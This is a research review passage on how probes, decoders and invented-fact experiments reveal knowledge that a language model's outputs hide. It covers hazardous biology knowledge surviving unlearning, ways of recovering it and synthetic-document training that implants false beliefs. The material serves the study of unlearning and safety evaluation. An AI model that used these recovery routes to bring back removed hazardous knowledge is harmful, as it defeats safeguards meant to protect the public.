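Option letters, cloze scores and written answers all come from the last step of a model's computation, so training that changes this step can keep a fact from showing up in any of them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes at an earlier step, while processing an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right.

### How a probe works

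A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer revises. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the final layer, the output layer uses the last token's activation to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. An activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole question and answer.

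To build a probe, a researcher collects factual questions and pairs each with a right answer and a wrong one. The model reads "At what temperature does gallium melt? 30 °C", and the researcher records the activation at the last token. The model then reads the same question with "232 °C", and the researcher records that activation too. After doing this for many questions, the researcher fits a logistic classifier to the recorded activations:

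*p* = sigmoid(**w**·**h** + *b*), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here **h** is the activation, **w** is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The product **w**·**h** is the sum of each number in the activation times its weight. Fitting sets **w** and *b* so that *p* is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. If the sum in brackets were 1.5 for "30 °C" and −0.8 for "232 °C", the probe would give them probabilities of 82% and 31%.

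Researchers usually fit one probe per layer, choose the best layer on a second set of questions and report the result on a third. The three sets must cover different facts. A classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always fit fewer than 4,096 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on its training facts is not evidence that the language model knows them.

Some probes work on multiple-choice questions instead. The model reads the question and all the options, and the probe uses the activation at the end of the prompt to predict which option is right.

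The model writes nothing in either design, so it can't refuse. The probability it gives to the opening words of a refusal doesn't affect the probe either, because the probe doesn't use the output layer, which computes that probability. Post-training could still change the activations, but the comparison of base and chat models by Du, Li and colleagues suggests that post-training has little effect on the patterns that separate true statements from false ones.

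Probing requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can use it only on models with downloadable weights. Each model also needs its own probe, because the same direction in two models' activations may not represent the same thing. To compare a model trained on manuals with one trained on warnings, an experimenter could train a probe for each on facts that both models learned from identical text, then test the probes on held-out facts whose framing differed.

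### Control tasks and selectivity

The main objection to probes is that the researcher trains them on correct answers, so a successful probe may have learned the task from those answers instead of detecting knowledge in the model. It may also respond to how plausible an answer sounds, which a model can represent without knowing the fact.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed a way to measure the first problem. They studied probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For comparison, they made a control task by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so they argued that only the probe itself could learn them. They defined

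selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A researcher could make a similar control for facts by labelling each answer right or wrong by coin toss, so that "30 °C" might count as right after every question and "copper" as wrong. Suppose a linear probe scores 85% with the real labels and 60% with the coin-toss labels, on test questions that reuse answers from the training questions. Its selectivity is the difference, 25 points. A larger neural network used as the probe might score 88% and 81%, a selectivity of 7 points. The larger network is more accurate on the real labels, but it learns arbitrary labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

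Hewitt and Liang found this sort of difference on the word-labelling task, where linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. Judging probes by selectivity could also change which layer looked best. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second but much less selective.

Later researchers questioned whether control tasks measure what they are meant to. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the ideal solution to a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for new words, which makes it unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This small gap made it the least selective method tested, although the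 paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that an activation identifies the word, and the word determines its random label, so the activation contains the information the control was supposed to exclude.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of by accuracy alone. A probe gets a worse score if it needs many examples or a complicated rule to reach its accuracy.

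High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe detects more than plausibility. If right answers tend to be familiar phrases and wrong ones tend to be odd, a probe that detects only familiarity will do well on the real labels and badly on the coin-toss labels, and so appear highly selective. One remedy is to choose answers that are each right for one question and wrong for another, so that the probe can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right. For example, a melting point of 30 °C is right for gallium and wrong for tin.

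Researchers can also design the control so that its probes can use the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help it solve a task directly. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher testing factual knowledge could likewise shuffle the labels only among answers of similar length or familiarity.

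### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues use a definition of knowledge that applies equally to a probe and to a model's output. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question. The model's knowledge of the fact, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score:

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

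The full definition averages *K* over every way of phrasing the question, though the experiments used only one phrasing per question. By a given scoring method, a model knows a fact perfectly if *K* is 1. It has hidden knowledge if scoring its activations gives a higher *K* than any output-based score does.

Gekhman and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B in which the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how six candidate answers score under three methods. In the second method, the model reads a candidate and judges whether it is true.

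| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

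The probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones. But even the highest score is below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no test the probe would have rejected all six. Comparing answers to the same question reveals knowledge that a fixed threshold would miss.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if it had not appeared. They trained the probes on about 2,000 other questions. For all three models and all four kinds of fact, the probe gave a higher average *K* than any of three output-based measures. Its average advantage over the best of these was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama 3 8B, which was fairly good at judging answers it read.

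On average, in 7.2% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate. Some of these successes could be luck, because a probe that scored answers at random would rank the right one first one time in six with five wrong candidates, and one time in 51 with fifty.

The researchers' training method rules out the possibility that the probes merely learned to recognise the model's first-choice answer. The right answers in the training set were the model's first choices, and the wrong ones were random alternatives. A probe that had learned only to recognise first choices would have given one of its lowest rankings to an answer the model never wrote.

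The comparison between the probe and the output favours the probe, because only the probe learned from the 2,000 labelled questions. A model trained on the same questions to judge answers might have closed part of the gap. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure that the right answer was on the list, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

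### Information the model does not use

A probe can find information in an activation that the rest of the model does not use. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table gives the model's accuracy and how many points higher the first probe scored.

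| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gain from probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Gain from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
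| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 |

The probes gained a lot on misconceptions and stereotypes but almost nothing on most tests of specialised knowledge. WMDP's biology questions resemble the specialised tests, so a probe would probably add little to the option-letter score of a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. *Inside-Out* found larger gaps, but the model there had no list of options, and showing a model the options seems to bring out much of what a probe would find.

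The large gains may partly come from answer patterns the probes learned in training. About half of the BBQ questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, but Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama's bias toward definite answers overrides its knowledge. But a probe trained on BBQ could also have learned that "undetermined" is often right, and a probe trained on TruthfulQA could have learned to avoid answers that sound like popular beliefs.

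They then altered the activations while the model was answering. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change needed for the second probe's scores to match the knowledge probe's, so the model should choose the option the knowledge probe favours. It raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen improved less, from 58.8% to 64.1%, although its probe scored 80.1%.

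This shows that later layers can act on the information once an intervention moves it to where they can use it. Before the intervention, the model evidently made little use of it. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, the direction that carried the right answer was nearly orthogonal to the one that carried the model's choice, about as far apart as random directions.

The intervention does not show where the information came from, because it passes on anything the probe learned from its training labels. Probes trained on one test often failed to help on another, which suggests that much of what they learned was specific to their own test, though some transferred between similar tests. The intervention also slightly improved Qwen's accuracy when it answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, from 41.7% to 44.2%.

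How much the difference between decodable and used information matters for hazardous knowledge depends on a person's access to the model. Information that never affects the output is of little use to someone who can only send the model questions. Someone who has the weights can try to extract it by training a probe, altering the activations or training the model further.

### Rare facts and facts from after training

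None of these experiments checked whether the models had read the facts. In *LUMOS*, Ye and colleagues checked this by searching the public training text of the OLMo 2 models for the names of people, places and other entities. They compared the most common names with names that appeared exactly once, and had another model write multiple-choice questions from the passages containing them. For facts from after training, they used questions about events later than 25 March 2025.

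The headline result, 84% separability against 54% correct expression, is for the 7-billion-parameter model and names that appeared once. The 54% is the share of four-option questions answered correctly. The 84% is the average score that a linear probe gave to right answers. It does not reflect the scores of wrong answers, so a probe that gave every answer 84% would produce the same figure.

A second probe in the study, SAPLMA, allows a fairer comparison. It scores all four options and picks the highest, so random guessing would get 25% right, as it would for the model. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered set of news questions excludes any that an OLMo 2 model answered correctly at least once without seeing the options.

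| Facts | Model's choices correct | SAPLMA's choices correct | Average linear-probe score for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common names | 86.5% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| Names that appeared once | 53.6% | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| News after training, all questions | 47.5% | 67.1% | 80.8% |
| News after training, filtered | 32.9% | 52.9% | 64.3% |

SAPLMA beats the model by 22 points on rare names and by 4 on common ones, which supports the claim that the model holds rare facts it often fails to express. The gap on rare names shrinks to 11 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of the gap comes from averaging the model's score over 11 replies, ten of them random samples. Its most probable choice would probably have been right more often.

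A probe can score well even when the model has no stored knowledge of the fact. The model could not have read about the events in the news questions, yet the linear probe gave the right answers an average score of 80.8%, almost as high as for facts in the training text. A probe with no useful information would average about 50%. Even on the filtered questions, the averages across all three model sizes ranged from 50.6% to 64.3%, and SAPLMA always did better than chance.

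Some of the right answers may have followed from older knowledge. Someone who knew which party led a country in 2024, for example, could often guess who would lead it a year later. Other right answers may simply have sounded more plausible than the alternatives. The effect also varied between sets of questions. On RealTime QA, another collection of news questions, the unfiltered averages ranged only from 41.6% to 55.7%.

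A score of 84% does not by itself show that a model has stored a fact. It is more informative to compare scores on facts the model has read with scores on comparable facts it hasn't. The two sets in *LUMOS* are not closely matched, because news questions differ from questions about obscure names in many ways besides the model's exposure to the facts. The search for exact names could also have missed a fact that appeared under a different name.

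### Linear probes after unlearning

Li and colleagues used a linear probe to test whether RMU, their unlearning method, had removed knowledge or only hidden it. They trained a four-way probe on half of the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity and tested it on the other half. In every layer, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that RMU had not merely hidden the knowledge.

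But a later result showed that a little further training restored most of an RMU model's biology score, so the facts were still in its parameters. The probe could have missed them because it reads activations, which contain only what the model has computed from the current text. RMU scrambles the activations in one layer and leaves the parameters of the later layers unchanged. Facts stored in those later layers can survive without affecting the activations, because the layers no longer receive a usable representation of the question.

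The facts were harder still to find because the probe had to identify the position of the right option, which required the model to have compared the options as well as recalled the fact. For biology, the probe also had only about 636 training examples, half of the questions, which is few for a probe with thousands of weights. A probe's failure is weak evidence that the parameters no longer hold the information, although success can show that it is present.

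In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result with a different method. They tested the "Who's Harry Potter" model, a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its developers had trained it on text in which generic terms replaced the names and terms from the books. By the developers' own measure, which is based on the books' names and terms appearing in the model's writing, its familiarity with the series had fallen by 77%.

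Lynch and colleagues wrote 1,239 trivia questions with the help of GPT-4 and gave each one two possible answers. They trained a probe on every layer of the original model and the unlearned model. The probes did equally well on both models when the wrong answer was easy to dismiss, but there was a noticeable, though fairly small, gap when it was more plausible. On both kinds of question, the probes found the right answer more often than the original model did when asked.

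The equal scores on easy questions are weak evidence, because a model that had never read the books might reject many wrong answers as implausible. The small gap on harder questions is better evidence that most of the knowledge survived. Ordinary questions led to the same conclusion, since the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia. The probes therefore mainly confirmed what a simple change of test had already shown.

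They also tried probes that learn without labels, by looking for a direction along which a statement and its opposite consistently get opposite scores. These probes have less opportunity to learn the answers from the researcher. They worked about as well for both models on easy questions, but their accuracy varied greatly between layers and was poor on hard questions.

### Decoders that write the answer

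Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, argue that choosing between options is too weak a test of what activations contain. They trained decoders that turn activations from a chosen layer into text. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output layer.

They first proved that a model's activations can encode a fact that has no effect on its output. The output layer gives each token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. If moving an activation in a certain direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the activation could encode the year of an event along that direction without affecting what the model writes.

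The theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the fact the activation contains, and an upper bound on how much the output contains. The lower bound depends on how far the fact shifts the activation along the direction, compared with random variation. The upper bound shrinks to zero as the direction's effect on the token scores becomes more even. Because the lower bound does not depend on the output layer, the activation can contain a great deal of information about the fact even when the output contains none.

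This shows that clean output can never prove that a fact is gone from the activations, but it doesn't show that real unlearning methods hide facts this way. The proof also covers only the final activation at a single step and assumes the random variation follows a bell curve. Most of the experiments used activations from earlier layers, and the layers after those could also discard or alter the information.

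Reisizadeh and colleagues trained the decoders on 80% of the questions that a model was supposed to have forgotten and tested them on the other 20%. One question asked in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. Three unlearned models gave the wrong year, but decoders on a layer near the end of each model produced the correct year, 2005.

Another language model graded the answers to WMDP's biology questions, which had been rewritten without answer options. Models unlearned with three methods related to gradient ascent scored almost zero in their ordinary output, yet the decoders recovered substantial content from them. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, but the decoders recovered more from RMU models than from models unlearned with NPO or a variant of NPO. A linear probe had suggested that RMU left almost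 nothing to recover.

Some of this could have come from the decoders themselves, which are large. The output layer of LLaMA2-7B, one of the models tested, has about 131 million weights (4,096 for each of 32,000 tokens), while a four-way linear probe on the same model has about 16,000. Training on hundreds of answers could teach a decoder what answers in the subject usually look like and which technical terms they contain. A grader that gives partial credit might reward that even if the decoder had recovered no particular fact.

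Related questions are another possible source, as in retraining tests on invented authors. For the material to forget, the researchers used a part of the TOFU benchmark with 400 questions, 20 about each of 20 invented authors. If they split the questions at random, the decoder would have trained on about 16 questions per author before answering the other four. The news questions have less obvious overlap, but there are only 100 of them, and a test on 20 has a margin of error of up to 22 points.

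A decoder is much less likely to guess a specific, unpredictable answer that appears in none of its training questions. The year 2005 is such an answer, though guessing recent years would sometimes produce it. The three models that revealed it came from the same original model, so they are not three independent successes. Recovery of long passages from news articles would be difficult to explain by guessing, but it was measured by overlap in wording with the true continuation, which gives some credit for common words.

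The comparison with the models' ordinary output is also uneven. The decoders were trained on similar questions, while the output layers were most recently trained not to answer them. Training a decoder is therefore much like the retraining test of Deeb and Roger, except that it changes only the last step. The decoder test needs the same comparison with a model that never saw the facts. The researchers report none, although for TOFU they could have used any model older than the benchmark.

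Reisizadeh and colleagues also built an unlearning method, PARS, that trains a model so that decoders on several layers fail at once. On the news articles, PARS cut a measure of word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.9. After 75 steps of retraining on part of the removed text, the measure rose to 26.8, compared with 41.5 for NPO. Some of that rise is probably new learning, because the test included the text used for retraining. PARS makes recovery harder, but once developers have trained a model against a decoder, that decoder's failure is no longer independent evidence that the information is gone.

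## Experiments with invented facts

If a model fails a question about gallium, it may never have read the answer, or it may have read it in a form that the question doesn't prompt it to recall. Researchers can rarely tell which for a model trained on web text, because nobody knows every sentence in which the fact appeared. Invented facts remove this uncertainty. If researchers make up a person and write every sentence about her, they know how often the model read her birthday, in what words and with what label. When a test fails to detect the fact, they can change one feature of the training text at a time until they find the cause. The facts are also harmless, so researchers can publish them in full.

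### Stored facts that questions miss

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. A program wrote six-sentence biographies, drawing each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

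A model trained on one fixed biography per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It answered 33% of the birth date questions correctly, where the date had always come straight after the name in the biography, and did poorly on the other details. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, after training on every biography 1,350 times.

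The same facts became far easier to reach when the model read them in several versions:

| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version | Fixed | 9.7% |
| 1 | One version | Random | 4.4% |
| 5 | Same sentences each time | Random each time | 70% |
| 5 | New sentences each time | Fixed | 41% |
| 5 | New sentences each time | Random each time | 96.6% |

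Changing the order of the details helped more than changing the words, and results from linear probes suggest why. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to predict a person's employer from the model's activations at successive points in the biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe's accuracy stayed at about 2% until the token just before the employer, where it jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, birth city and degree works for Meta, rather than linking Meta to the person's name. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost perfect before the model had read any of the six details. In a second test, the model read only the name, and the probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

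A model can therefore fail a question about a fact it has stored. This model could complete the biography, so the employer was in its parameters, but it did not recall the employer when a question gave only the person's name. Even a probe failed when the model read only the name. A cloze test that supplied the earlier sentences would have succeeded, which is a good reason to test storage with the original passage, as Calderon and colleagues did.

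Other training text also affected whether the model could answer. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original group, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining also helped, and accuracy on the other half was 86.6% even with one fixed biography per person.

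These results complicate any comparison between original and rewritten documents. If a developer replaced several differently worded manuals with one standard warning, scores on questions could fall even though the warning contained every fact. Rewriting could also raise scores. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite rare but important documents in several ways, because this makes their facts easier to retrieve. A safety team that turned each hazardous document into a lesson, a conversation and a news report might unintentionally make the hazardous facts easier to retrieve too.

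Later work suggests that facts learned in one rigid form are easier to retrieve in models that already know ordinary language. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made pretrained models memorise invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, which stood for a relation such as "mother". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs. In one test, the model memorised 100 pairs of authors and works, and the fine-tuning used only one pair and one wording. The model then correctly answered every question in that wording and 75% of questions in new wordings. The general approach worked in eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

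The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues' models had already learned what an author was, while Allen-Zhu and Li's were trained only on biographies. Wu and colleagues' answers also came almost directly after the name, as the birth dates did in the biographies. Still, a little fine-tuning on other facts was enough to make memorised facts available, as in Deeb and Roger's retraining tests.

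### Asking in the direction of the text

A model can also fail because a question reverses the order in which the training text presented a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first, and wrote each in 30 paraphrases that kept the original order.

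| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

These scores are from the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50.0% score is lower partly because it is hard to reproduce a whole description word for word. Scores on reversed questions were also near zero with smaller models, more data and different training settings. Including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements are reversible, did not help either.

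A likelihood test would also have missed these facts. Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes. The models could still reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

The evidence from real facts is weaker, because outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data. In tests by Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it could name their famous child 33% of the time. Training to protect people's privacy might have made GPT-4 less likely to answer, but Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same imbalance.

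Framing can change the order in which a text presents the parts of a fact. An instruction might read "To give glass a deep blue colour, add cobalt", while a warning reads "Keep cobalt out of the furnace, because it turns glass deep blue". The question "Which metal gives glass a deep blue colour?" follows the order of the instruction, and "What colour does cobalt give glass?" follows the order of the warning. A model trained on warnings could fail almost every question like the first, even though it would pass a test made up of questions like the second. Experimenters therefore need to match the order of the questions to each model's training text, or ask every model in both orders and report the scores separately.

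A question made by reversing a statement can be unfair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a statement's reversal does not always follow from it. Gallium melts at about 30 °C, but someone asked for a metal that melts at about that temperature could reasonably say caesium, which melts at about 28.5 °C.

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid much of the problem, as they did in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. One likely reason is that the answer options include the missing name, so the model can start from each name and recall the fact in the direction it learned. The Wikipedia facts in those tests may also have appeared in both orders in the training text, whereas Berglund and colleagues' invented facts did not.

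Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They reduced it by also training on each text with its words in reverse order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that models trained on ordinary next-token prediction score near 0% on reversed questions. Training Gemma-3 4B to restore hidden parts of statements raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to zero unless the hidden part was sometimes the name that the reversed question would ask for.

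Even when the method worked, the model seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the change in activations between them from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The analysis used few facts and could have missed a more complicated connection. But if the two directions are separate, an unlearning method could remove one and leave the other, and testing only one direction would not reveal this.

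### Tags for reliable and unreliable sources

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of framing among these studies. It varied what the text implied about a fact's truth, which none of the experiments above did, and kept the statements otherwise the same.

Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text included definitions that linked each alias to a person, along with questions and answers that referred to the person only by alias, such as a question about what xyz did for a living. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did, so a model that relied on the second kind would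 predict the wrong answers.

After this first stage, they trained the model on new aliases using definitions alone. Some definitions had the reliable tag and others had the unreliable one, but this time all were correct. The model did better on questions about the aliases with the reliable tag, though it should have done equally well on both groups if the tags had no effect. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It was larger when the question asked only for the name behind an alias.

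The model still learned from definitions tagged as unreliable. In the first stage, misleading definitions made its answers slightly worse than no definitions did, so it must have absorbed some of them. It also learned to predict the words of both kinds of definition equally well. A cloze test that repeated the original definition would therefore have missed the tag's effect, which appeared only when the model had to use the definition to answer a different question.

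A linear probe on the model's activations failed to identify which tag had introduced an alias. This suggests that the model did not retrieve the source's reliability when it answered. More likely, the tag had changed how the model learned from the definition. The probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in training. This fits the reversal curse, because a question about the alias then follows the order of the training text.

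There was one exception. When the question asked for the name behind an alias, the model did even better with definitions that had a third tag it had never seen before than with those that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. The tags had a stronger effect in larger models, and the effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters.

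The tags marked statements as true or false, which most real warnings do not. "Do not leave gallium on a sunny windowsill, because it melts at about 30 °C" presents the melting point as true, so the warning is no reason to expect a model to learn it less well. The tags are more like text that calls a claim false or fictional. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried the ordinary words "is" and "isn't" in place of random tags, without the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better as measured by questions asking directly for the name, but not by questions about details such as where the person had lived. In an informal post on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan reports that simply labeling a document false did little to lower a model's belief in it. Attributing the document to a known fiction writer, or adding a denial from a credible expert, lowered belief more.

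### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

A model may repeat an invented fact when asked about it and ignore it everywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, set out three measures of how closely an implanted fact resembles one from pretraining:

- **Use in related contexts.** They implanted the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, then asked the model to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The oven temperature affects the answer, but the question doesn't mention it.
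- **Resistance to challenge.** They asked the model to find errors in a text containing the claim, told it to reason from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim.
- **Similarity to real knowledge.** They used linear probes to test whether the model's activations treated the claim as true.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. The first put the fact in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The second, mechanistic editing, changed specific parameters associated with the fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on about 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that a language model had written as if the fact were true.

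| Test | Prompt | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related contexts | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Mostly passed |
| Resistance to challenge | Mostly failed | Failed | Passed, except for the least plausible facts |
| Ordinary truth probes | Mostly passed | Poor | Passed, except for the least plausible facts |
| Stricter truth probes | Failed | Failed | Passed only for the most plausible facts |

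The documents' success fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety among the documents was an important reason they worked. Plausibility also mattered. A model trained to accept the implausible claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

For the stricter probes, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, then trained classifiers to separate false statements from true ones. The classifiers detected all the implanted false facts except events dated after the model's training text ended and some dated just before. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieved a fact, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifiers may have picked up on that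 style.

### Knowing a claim and believing it

In these experiments, "believing" a statement means treating it as true when answering questions and carrying out tasks. A model can learn that someone made a claim without believing it, for example from articles that debunk a popular myth.

This difference matters for hazardous knowledge because a model can reveal a fact that it has learned to treat as false. Suppose a developer labels a document about gallium as false, and the model learns both the label and the document. When asked for gallium's melting point, the model may give some other temperature, and a test would record that it doesn't know the fact. But a user who suspected that the label was wrong could ask what temperature the document gave and get the real number, 30 °C.

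A model can also retain a fact that contradicts its belief. One of Slocum and colleagues' models wrote, while reasoning about cakes, that 350 °F was common advice, but then settled on 450 °F. Anyone who recorded only the final answer would have concluded that the model had lost the true temperature. The same problem affects experiments that train models on false biology documents to displace real knowledge.

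A model's agreement with a claim is also poor evidence that it believes the claim, because it may just be following its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put tagged false facts in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. When the unmodified model agreed with one, it nearly always named the prompt as its source. They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document in the same kind of tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

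Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised this rate. They warn that the model might have learned only to stop naming its source. To look for hidden disbelief, they translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms were common when the unmodified model processed a false fact and rare in the trained models. This suggests that the training changed more than the wording of the answers, but the method would miss any disbelief that doesn't translate into such words.

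### From invented facts to hazardous ones

The biography models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained on each biography hundreds of times. A larger model's training data may include a hazardous fact only a few times among trillions of tokens, but the surrounding text has usually taught the model much of the subject, so it could work out an answer it had never memorised. Invented birthdays rule this out by design, so these experiments show how a model retrieves an isolated fact but not how it might reconstruct one.

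Most of the other experiments used fine-tuning, in which a few facts dominate a short period of training. Facts learned this way may be easier to remove or override than facts from pretraining, and Deeb and Roger suspected this of the birthdays they invented. This objection applies less to the reversal curse, because Berglund and colleagues cite the same failure in models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch, and separate evidence from pretrained models.

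The invented facts are also mostly single statements, while hazardous knowledge often consists of procedures, which require the steps in order, the conditions for each step and a way to recognise mistakes. A model could learn a whole procedure from one manual and still fail to answer a question about step six unless the prompt supplied the first five, just as the biography models needed the earlier sentences to name an employer.

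## Pretraining experiments that delete, rewrite or tag text

Real hazardous facts, unlike invented ones, are already scattered through billions of web pages, so researchers have to find the relevant text, change it and train a model again. They usually train two models with the same architecture, settings and amount of training, one on the original text and the other on a version in which they have deleted, rewritten or tagged the hazardous passages. They then give both models the same tests.

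This design deals with some of the weaknesses of the tests. If the answer options make some of a benchmark's questions guessable, both models can use the same shortcuts, so shortcuts alone are unlikely to produce a large gap between their scores. The design also provides a model that never read the text in question, which most unlearning studies lack.

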